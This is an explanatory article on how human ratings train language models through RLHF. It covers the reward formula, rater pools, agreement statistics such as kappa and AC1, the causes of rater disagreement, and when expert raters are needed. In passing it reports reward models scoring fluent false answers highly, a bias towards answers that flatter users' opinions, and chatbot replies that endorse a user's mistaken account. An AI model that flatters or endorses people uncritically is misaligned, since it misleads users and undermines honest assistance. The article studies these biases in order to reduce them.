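# Rater bias, rater expertise and diverse rater pools in human feedback for language models

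## How human ratings become a training signal

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of writing to continue text one fragment at a time. This training alone does not make it a good assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that was given a sentence to complete about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore train such models further, partly using judgments from raters, people who evaluate a model's answers for pay or on request. Raters' knowledge and personal preferences both affect the finished model. Raters also often disagree, so developers must decide whether a given disagreement is an error to remove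 or a difference between people that the model should accommodate.

### From prompt to trained model

Human ratings usually become a training signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well under a reward learned from those ratings. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard approach, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step.

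The process starts with prompts, the requests that a model has to answer. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on its website, and raters wrote the rest. Raters also wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to imitate those answers. The model then produced four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a rater ranked the answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference comparisons, each a judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another.

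The comparisons are used to train a reward model, a second language model altered to output a single number instead of text. After training, it tends to give the higher number to the answer the rater preferred. In the last step, the main model answers prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm shifts the main model towards answers with higher scores. No rater looks at these answers. The reward model replaces the raters for 256,000 rounds of practice, so a quirk in their judgements affects the main model far more often than any rater expressed it.

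Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works well. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers often reward the model using automatic checks of its answers instead of raters, so ratings matter most for tasks where no such check exists.

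### What the formula assumes about raters

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, and the sigmoid function turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, because only the gap matters. In training, each comparison gives the reward model a penalty of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). The penalty is 0.13 if the rater's choice scored two points higher than the other answer and 2.13 if it scored two points lower. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce the penalty.

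The formula assumes that every answer has one underlying strength, the same for all raters, and that each vote is a noisy reading of it. It does not record who voted. A pool in which every rater picks answer A over answer B seven times in ten therefore yields the same comparisons, and the same scores, as a pool in which 70% of raters always pick A and 30% always pick B. The scores don't show whether the votes for B are slips by raters who lean towards A or the settled view of a minority.

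The formula can still predict votes accurately. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that, in Anthropic's early data, the score gaps from a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings alone matched the observed shares of votes very closely. So a gap is a fair summary of how a pool of raters splits, but it contains no information about why they split.

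That matters because of what optimisation does to the gap. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A. Turning the formula round, the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The main model then trains for high reward minus a KL penalty, a charge that grows as its probabilities move away from those of the starting model, which discourages it from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. The ideal end point of this trade-off has a known form, which appears in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024):

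trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

The symbol β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, and β is 0.1, the trained model favours A by e^(0.847/0.1), or about 4,780 to 1. Equivalently, a weight of 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | Odds of A over B in the trained model (β = 0.1) |
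|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 4,780 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

With a weight of 1, the model would reproduce the 70/30 split exactly. InstructGPT used 0.02, which raises those odds to the fiftieth power. A real training run may stop well short of these ideal end points, but the lower weight still pushes the model towards the majority's choice. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that needs no separate reward model, solves the same mathematical problem, so the same arithmetic applies.

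This sharpening helps with the pool of waverers, because individual raters got it wrong three times in ten and the model almost never does. With the pool of two camps, it means that 30% of people almost never get the answer they wanted. The standard method does this by default, but other rules for combining ratings can behave differently.

### Four ways a rating can mislead

Random errors, such as misreading an answer, clicking the wrong box or guessing, are the least troublesome kind because they differ from rating to rating and tend to cancel in an average. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of the method to summaries, single raters agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the most common verdict among three raters agreed with them on 77%. A reward model also seems to average out some of these errors. Bai and colleagues found that their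 largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than did the raters who had supplied its training data, though they suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons was poor.

Extra votes help much less when nobody in the pool can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing dead links. Testing a link takes seconds, but noticing a wrong drug dose or a misstated point of law takes training. The reward model trained on these ratings similarly scored a fluent account of the American Electoral College with false numbers much higher than a plain admission of ignorance. Researchers had written both answers, and Bai and colleagues think the unfamiliar style may partly explain the failure.

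Averaging ratings does not remove a shared bias, meaning one that most raters have in the same direction, and a bigger pool only measures it more precisely. Lambert lists several, including preferences for long answers and for answers that flatter the user's opinions. The developer's instructions to raters can also create a shared bias. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the cause was their instruction to raters to reward humility about what one knows.

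Raters can be careful and well informed yet unlike most of the people who will use the model. When raters disagree because their values, experience or professional outlook differ, the disagreement is a perspective difference. If a pool comes mostly from one group, the dataset will slant toward that group's outlook. This is perspective bias, and the raters' agreement with each other will hide it. In *Position*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that developers discard much legitimate variation by treating it as noise. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in over 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. If that is even roughly right, a model in which raters merely waver describes real raters poorly. Xu and colleagues concede that error is hard to tell from real variation in practice,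 so the exact fraction should be treated with some caution.

The right remedy depends on the kind of rating error, so it helps to identify the error before spending money on it. Collecting more ratings per answer reduces random error, but no number of laypeople can replace a cardiologist's judgement, and even cardiologists may share a professional blind spot. Correcting a shared bias requires changing the task or adjusting the ratings afterwards, while perspective bias requires different raters.

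In measurement theory, reliability is how consistent ratings are across raters or occasions, and validity is how well they measure what they are meant to measure. If every rater in a pool prefers the answer with the dead link, the ratings are perfectly reliable but worthless as a measure of accuracy. When people split evenly on how blunt an assistant should be, agreement is low, but the ratings may still accurately record what people want.

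Whether a rating is valid also depends on what the developer set out to measure, which can change within a single project. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed the order in the final evaluations. A rating that was sound for one purpose could therefore be wrong for the other, even if the rater made no mistake.

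### The first large rater pools

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took four screening tests. In two of them, they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers on each. In the third, they wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a soft cut-off of 6. In the fourth, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI used this question because it could not legally hire by demographic group.

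Half of the screening favored candidates whose judgments matched the researchers'. This is a sensible way to filter out careless candidates, but it also removes careful ones who disagreed with the researchers.

Only 19 of the contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and none was over 64. Nearly 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree, and none had a doctorate. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so the survey gives only a rough picture of the pool.

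The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, where random choice between two answers would give about 50%. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors, who were not screened and produced no training data. These raters agreed with each other slightly more often, 77.3% of the time, so screening did not appear to raise agreement, although the two groups may have rated comparisons of different difficulty. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the first did. The researchers also divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of raters in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of raters in the excluded group with 69.6%. The ratings therefore carried over well to other people from the same labour market, but this design could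 not show whether they carry over to people outside it.

To limit costs, most comparisons went to only one contractor each. A 70/30 split among raters was therefore rarely visible on any one prompt, and it reached the reward model only as contradictory votes scattered across similar prompts. In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model followed the preferences of their raters, of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and of the customers who supplied the prompts. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

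Anthropic recruited its early raters from American workers with a high qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later added people from Upwork. When the company assessed its pool, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. Staff read samples of workers' conversations with the model and kept the people who wrote well and varied their topics, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They did not filter raters on agreement, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Raters could mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted all others equally.

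When Bai and colleagues later compared the raters' choices with their own, the choices matched about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor compared with similar projects. It is hard to judge how bad this is, because Anthropic had left the criteria open and so had no clear standard for its raters to meet. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. But crowdworkers had also provided the training ratings, so if they shared a taste, the model would have scored higher for matching it. Bai and colleagues advised caution about the result.

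Such details soon became scarce. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their data, repeats OpenAI's description of the InstructGPT pool but finds no further information for GPT-4 or later work. According to Xu and colleagues, who draw on published analyses, developers of major models almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. The best-documented pools are therefore old and small, and current ones may not resemble them.

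### Where human judgement enters in 2026

Language models used as AI graders now do much of the rating in place of people, largely because they cost less. Lambert, whose textbook was last revised in November 2026, says a single human preference comparison costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI grader costs less than a cent. Academic studies often find that AI comparisons train models about as well as human ones. The leading companies still buy human comparisons and regard them as a competitive advantage. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over some six weeks, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. Some researchers send the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

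Human judgement can also enter before any answer exists, through a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for grading answers. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has hard rules, such as requiring exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period, and softer principles about clarity and engaging language. Other rubrics weight each thing the answer should contain from 1 to 5 points and deduct points for common mistakes. An AI grader applies the rubric, and the score serves as the reward.

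In specialised fields, an expert can write the rubric's criteria. To save money, developers often have a language model draft them, sometimes from a reference answer, in which case the criteria depend heavily on who wrote that answer. Both methods share the problems of ordinary ratings. A writer who does not know the field may leave out the most important criterion, and a rubric by one author reflects only that person's judgment.

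Developers also need people to check the AI graders. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Human bias is low only by comparison, since the same book also lists human biases. An AI grader is therefore more reliable in the sense used above, but averaging its ratings does not remove its errors. One known fault is rating its own answers above those of other models. Developers can compare the grader with human-made benchmarks and reference labels, but this can only expose faults that the human labels do not share. If the raters who supplied those labels favoured long answers, the comparison will not reveal the same bias in the grader.

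## Measuring how far raters agree and finding out why they differ

When only one rater judges each answer, as happened with most answers for InstructGPT, nobody can see where raters would have disagreed. A new project should therefore start with a pilot batch of a hundred or more answers that several raters judge independently. Calculating how often they agree is simple, but finding out why they differ takes more work. The reason determines whether the developer should retrain the raters, rewrite the instructions or keep the disagreement in the data.

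### The measures and what they suit

Raw agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who label at random will still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each approved the same share of answers but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close ratings on a scale, so a 4 against a 5 counts as less disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

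When raters compare two answers shown in random order and must pick one, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters therefore gives a kappa of about 0.45, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and its researchers gives about 0.26.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

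Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits large pools where few people see the same answers. The developer chooses how to count disagreement, for example by treating all category mismatches alike or by squaring the distance between two scores.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no labels, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" labels averaged across raters. This estimate never exceeds 50%, whereas kappa's approaches 100% as one label's share approaches 100%.

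Researchers usually measure agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. Of its several versions, a "consistency" ICC ignores the offset when one rater always scores a point below another, while an "absolute agreement" ICC counts it as disagreement. Absolute agreement is the safer choice for training a reward model on the raw scores.

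James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, matches them to data roughly as follows.

| Kind of rating | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, two raters | Cohen's kappa | Unstable when one label dominates |
| Categories, three or more raters | Fleiss' kappa, a version for larger groups | The same, and every answer needs equally many ratings |
| Any scale, with missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha | Depends on how one counts distance |
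| Categories, one label very common | Gwet's AC1 | Less familiar, and can look high for careless raters |
| Numerical scores | ICC | Depends on the version |

Most papers interpret kappa with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and called arbitrary: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff asks for an alpha of at least 0.80 and allows tentative conclusions down to 0.667. An ICC above 0.75 usually counts as good. Nobody derived these cut-offs from the effect of rater agreement on a trained model. James reports objections that fixed thresholds are too rigid for subjective tasks, and a proposal to compare a study's agreement with that of a repeat of the same study. The thresholds are probably best used as a prompt to examine the ratings more closely rather than as a pass mark.

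### When almost every answer passes

Suppose two raters approve or reject 100 answers and agree on 84. How good that is depends heavily on how often they approve.

| | Both approve | They differ | Both reject | Chance agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each approves 90% | 82 | 16 | 2 | 82% | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Each approves 50% | 42 | 16 | 42 | 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 |

In the first row, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox.

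In practice, raters often agree on most items yet get a low kappa because one label is much more common than the others. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether a document fully resolved a search query, and raters said yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846 on the same answers, which together imply raw agreement of about 88%. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa fell to 0.000 on some subsets despite high raw agreement. This happens whenever one rater gives every item the same label, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of court decisions, notes that when labels are nearly this uniform, small changes in the data can change kappa a lot, even pushing it below zero. Kappa was 0.91 on another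 measure in that study, where the values were well spread out.

Papers often respond to this problem by reporting AC1, which is higher. That is reasonable for measuring how often raters match overall, but kappa's low value reflects how rarely they agree on which answers to reject. In the first row of the table, each rater rejected ten answers but only two of those were the same, so these ratings do little to catch bad answers.

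AC1 can hide careless rating. If a careful rater rejects ten answers in a hundred and a careless one approves them all unread, their kappa is 0 but their AC1 is 0.89.

In *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026), two raters with legal training graded statements of law that language models had drawn from European court decisions, and most of their marks were the highest available. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.96, and an AI grader's agreement with each of them was 0.91 and 0.93. Yet the humans rated statements from well-established cases higher than those from recent ones (2.66 versus 2.35 out of 3), while the AI grader's scores for the two groups did not differ significantly. Two other AI graders gave every statement top marks.

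A developer should therefore report the counts alongside kappa and AC1, and preferably include some likely failures in the pilot. Error margins matter too, because a pilot of 100 answers is too small to distinguish "moderate" from "substantial" agreement. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% range of 0.54 to 0.82 for the second row's kappa and −0.14 to 0.36 for the first row's.

### How many raters each answer needs

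Individual ratings can be unreliable while their average is fairly dependable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when a single rating has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Reliability of one rating | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

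We can check the formula against the study of search results, in which 46 raters graded documents from 0 to 4 and each document received at least three grades. Schmidt and colleagues report an alpha of 0.571 for one rater's grade, which is below Krippendorff's standard. From that value, the formula predicts 0.80 for the average of three raters, and the measured ICC was 0.802. Reaching 0.90 would take seven raters, so later improvements require more additional raters than earlier ones.

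The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. It treats everything raters have in common as signal and everything else as noise. A shared bias therefore raises r and makes the average look more reliable, and even a very stable average can hide two groups of raters who disagree.

### What the numbers leave open

These statistics measure reliability, not validity. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may too, because they push people towards superficial judgements. To catch mistakes that raters share, a developer has to compare their ratings with something outside the pool. In a pilot, the developer can include answers with known errors, such as a dead link or a wrong drug dose, and count how many raters notice them.

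Low agreement is just as ambiguous. In the pool of waverers, each rater picks answer A 70% of the time, while in the pool of two fixed camps, 70% of raters always pick A and 30% always pick B. Three raters chosen at random from either pool will split two to one 63% of the time. If each person rates each pair only once, no agreement statistic can tell the pools apart. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies a hate speech dataset with three raters per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split might reflect a real difference over where offence begins or one person's misreading of the post. The same difficulty arises with experts, since psychiatrists, physicians and lawyers also disagree, partly through error and partly because their outlooks differ.

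### Finding the cause

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement over whether an answer is safe. Raters may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, which calls for training and quality control. The instructions may be ambiguous, in which case the developer should clarify them. Raters may also hold different values, which training or rewording will not fix, so the developer has to decide how to accommodate them. The second and third sources overlap, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing whose values it will reflect.

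Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort the causes of disagreement by whether they arise in the material, the task or the rater. Disagreement may also come from the combination of text and labels, since the same text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another. Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which is closer to noise.

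A developer can try to find out why raters differ by asking them for a sentence of explanation for each rating in the pilot, or at least for those where they split. Some explanations make the cause clear, for example when one rater points to a false statement that the others missed. But Oesterling and colleagues warn that written reasons add to the cost and may mislead, because people often cannot report how they reached a decision and give a plausible justification afterwards. It therefore makes sense to check a written reason before relying on it.

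Repeated items provide evidence that doesn't depend on self-report. In the two imaginary pools, a rater who wavers will give the same verdict twice only 58% of the time, and a rater with a settled view always will. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set out four such checks:

- showing the same item again later, to see whether the rater has a stable view at all
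- rewording the item without changing its meaning, to see whether the rater is reacting to the wording
- reversing the order of the two answers, to detect raters who favour a position
- comparing a rater's verdicts on different items that raise the same issue

Many raters contradict themselves on these checks, and not all of them are careless. Raters can also get a perfect score and still interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Their disagreement will look like a difference of values when they are answering different questions.

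Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, to find out whether they disagree because of interpretation or perspective. A statistical alternative is to compare groups of raters who score alike overall and look for items on which they still differ. If rewriting the instructions makes the disagreement disappear, it was probably a difference of interpretation. If raters understand the criterion the same way and still disagree, a difference of perspective becomes much more likely.

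Comparing agreement within and between groups helps to locate systematic differences among raters. Suppose nurses agree with one another at a kappa of 0.6, and so do patients, but nurses agree with patients at only 0.2. The two groups then differ systematically, which an overall kappa would have hidden. If agreement is equally low within and between groups, that grouping doesn't explain the disagreement, though another might. With a small pilot and many possible groupings, some gaps will appear by chance, so a developer should confirm any finding on fresh ratings.

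Oesterling and colleagues automated part of the work of finding out why raters differ. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in the same 350 conversations. A language model marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". The researchers then fitted a short set of rules to each rater's judgments and compared it with rules fitted to experts' judgments.

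Some raters marked conversations unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, even if the model replied safely. Clearer instructions should help prevent this mistake. Other raters objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered those replies safe, but the rules didn't clearly cover them, so it is hard to call the raters wrong.

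The same method revealed differences between groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the model replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Such examples are suggestive at best. Oesterling and colleagues make no causal claims about age, and some rules that looked unique to a group only redescribed verdicts that everyone shared. They also validated the method mainly on AI graders' verdicts, which may be easier to reduce to rules than people's.

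Researchers can also track how raters read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to record which parts of two answers raters looked at. Raters reread the answer they chose more often than the one they rejected. Reading less of an answer was not associated with more disagreement, so skimming is weak evidence that a rating is wrong.

AI graders may help find the items worth investigating. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) called a text clear if two people agreed on its label and ambiguous if they did not, then compared AI graders with a third person. The graders' agreement with that person fell sharply on the ambiguous texts, where the graders also disagreed more with one another. The study attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or instructions, but a difficult question with one right answer would produce the same pattern. AI can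 also be used to predict human disagreement directly, but *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason with automatically checked rewards did worse at this where human ratings varied most.

### What splits raters of chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, first released in October 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two public preference datasets. They estimated that under a quarter of disagreements are pure error. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers and drew on 189 raters, with four comparing each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and drew on about 1,000 raters. Three to five of them scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers took the difference between scores as the preference.

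Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, only "fair" on the usual scale. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as split if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded pairs with high disagreement, so anyone using it would have missed many of the split pairs.

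The researchers read 100 split pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then tested the categories on 50 new pairs from each dataset. A disagreement can have several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
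| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
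| Errors | False or broken content in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Raters generally favour long answers, but individuals often differ over how much detail they want. The refusal figures depend on the prompts, and MultiPref includes some prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. They inferred the causes by reading the answers, so they could identify a plausible reason for a split but not confirm that it had influenced the raters. Their "errors" class covers faults in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, and no category covers raters who clicked the wrong button. A split caused by a misclick on a pair with one long and one short answer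 could easily be classified under "length". The researchers' agreement with each other on the categories was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 and alphas of 0.68 and 0.62. The table is a good guide to what raters might be disagreeing about, but it can't establish how many of them had a considered view.

The second half of the study has stronger evidence. The researchers trained reward models on each dataset, using either the majority vote or every individual vote, and tested whether the gap between two responses' scores could identify split pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random split pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, where 0.5 is chance. The standard Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2 with majority votes, and 0.44 and 0.49 with all votes. Two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40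 on MultiPref. Even when trained on every vote, the standard models were no better than chance at identifying split pairs.

This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that score gaps matched the shares of votes, because the gaps can be right on average over many pairs and still fail to identify the pairs that split raters. Models that predicted a range of scores for each answer did better, reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and up to 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but they are still far from dependable.

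AI graders were similarly decisive. With a widely used grading prompt, the grader named a winner in 73.1% of MultiPref pairs where people agreed on a preference and 73.8% where they split. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%, rising to 65.0% for the strongest splits. When raters split over whether a model should comply or refuse, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Between two refusals, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help usually won, and a plain statement of inability usually lost. On vague prompts, answers covering several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, against 6.94 for those that asked the user to clarify.

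Zhang and colleagues then inspected the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the AI grader preferred compliance every time. They recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability, because a model loses points when its developer has deliberately chosen a cautious policy. The tests would then no longer measure how models handle contested requests, so those prompts should have a separate test. The graders and reward models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

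Wang, He and colleagues (2026) have since reanalysed both datasets in *Diffusion Reward Models*. In MultiPref, raters took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs but agreed completely on harmlessness for 87.1%. In HelpSteer2, 43.5% of answers had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, and 28.2% had ratings in separate clusters. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of structured disagreement. The results confirm that the disagreement is large and depends on what raters are asked to judge, but with so few ratings per answer, gaps between ratings can easily arise by chance. The reanalysis isn't an independent replication because it uses the same data, and nobody appears to have repeated the ten-cause classification with new raters.

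A developer with a pilot batch can do better than either study, because the raters are still available to answer questions.

| Pattern in the pilot | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| High raw agreement, kappa near zero | One label dominates, or a rater approves everything | Inspect the counts and add answers likely to fail |
| High agreement, but raters miss known faults | Shared bias or lack of knowledge | Change the task or bring in experts; extra votes won't help |
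| Raters change their verdicts on repeated items | Guessing, fatigue or no settled view | Simplify the task and collect more ratings per answer |
| Steady raters explain a criterion differently | Ambiguous instructions | Rewrite the criterion and run the pilot again |
| Agreement is high within groups and low between them | Perspective difference, or a different reading of the task | Interview both groups; if the difference remains, keep it |
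| One rater differs from all the others | Misread task, or a view that is rare in the pool | Check the reasons and repeated items before excluding anyone |
| Splits cluster on length, format or vague prompts | Taste, or missing information about the user | Specify the user's needs where possible and record the split |

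## Deciding when experts are needed and finding them in law and medicine

Experts can catch errors that lay raters miss, such as a wrong drug dose. But they cost far more and are hard to find, so it helps to work out first which parts of an answer need them.

### A test for choosing raters

In most cases, the need for expert raters depends on whether a lay person can check the answer in the time allowed and whether the rating is a matter of fact, professional judgement or taste.

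Checking an answer is often easier than writing one. A rater who could not have named the right statute can still confirm in a few minutes that it contains a quoted sentence, if given the text. But that rater could not tell whether a later court decision had changed how judges read the sentence, and probably wouldn't think to look.

Who should rate an answer depends on the kind of question. Any rater who can find the right answer can judge a matter of fact. Questions of professional judgement, such as whether a three-week cough warrants an X-ray, need experts, because training improves these choices even though it does not settle them. Tone, length and layout are matters of taste, best judged by the people who will read the answers. Patients, for example, can judge whether a leaflet is clear to them better than a cardiologist can.

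One answer usually raises several kinds of question at once. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about an eviction notice.

| Part of the answer | What the rating turns on | Suitable raters |
|---|---|---|
| The link to the court form works | Fact, which takes seconds to check | Any careful rater |
| The notice period is right | Fact, but it depends on the place and the type of tenancy | A local housing lawyer, or a lay rater with a lawyer's reference answer |
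| The tenant should negotiate before going to court | Professional judgement | Several housing lawyers |
| The tone is reassuring and the length is right | Taste | Tenants |

A single overall preference combines all four judgements. If the developer asks for a separate rating for each, the lawyers can skip rating the link and the tone.

Planting known errors in the pilot shows what lay people can check in the time allowed. If they catch 45 of 50 errors by majority vote, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 79% to 96%. That rate may be good enough for recipes but not for drug doses.

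### Lay and expert raters on the same answers

Anyone can say whether a reply meant as emotional support feels supportive. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay people also notice what the reply does. They had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times: with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist.

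The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours in three groups. Soothing replies comfort the user, reframing replies offer another way to see the situation, and endorsing replies mainly agree with the user's account of what happened and who is to blame. Endorsement is sometimes right, because some users have suffered an injustice. But it can also strengthen a user's mistaken view of a quarrel, and a warm tone makes the endorsement easy to overlook.

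Two raters from a university counselling programme marked 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults recruited through the research site Prolific rated the same 60 and 30 more, with about three people per reply. Both groups marked whether each behaviour was present and, if so, how strong it was.

| Behaviour | Lay majority saw it when both trained raters did | Lay majority saw none when both trained raters saw none | Agreement between single lay raters (ICC) | Agreement between the trained raters (weighted kappa) |
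|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had marked, even though endorsement was on their checklist. The 30 were probably among the clearest cases, because both trained raters had to agree on them. The sample is small, and the 95% range for the detection rate is 42% to 75%.

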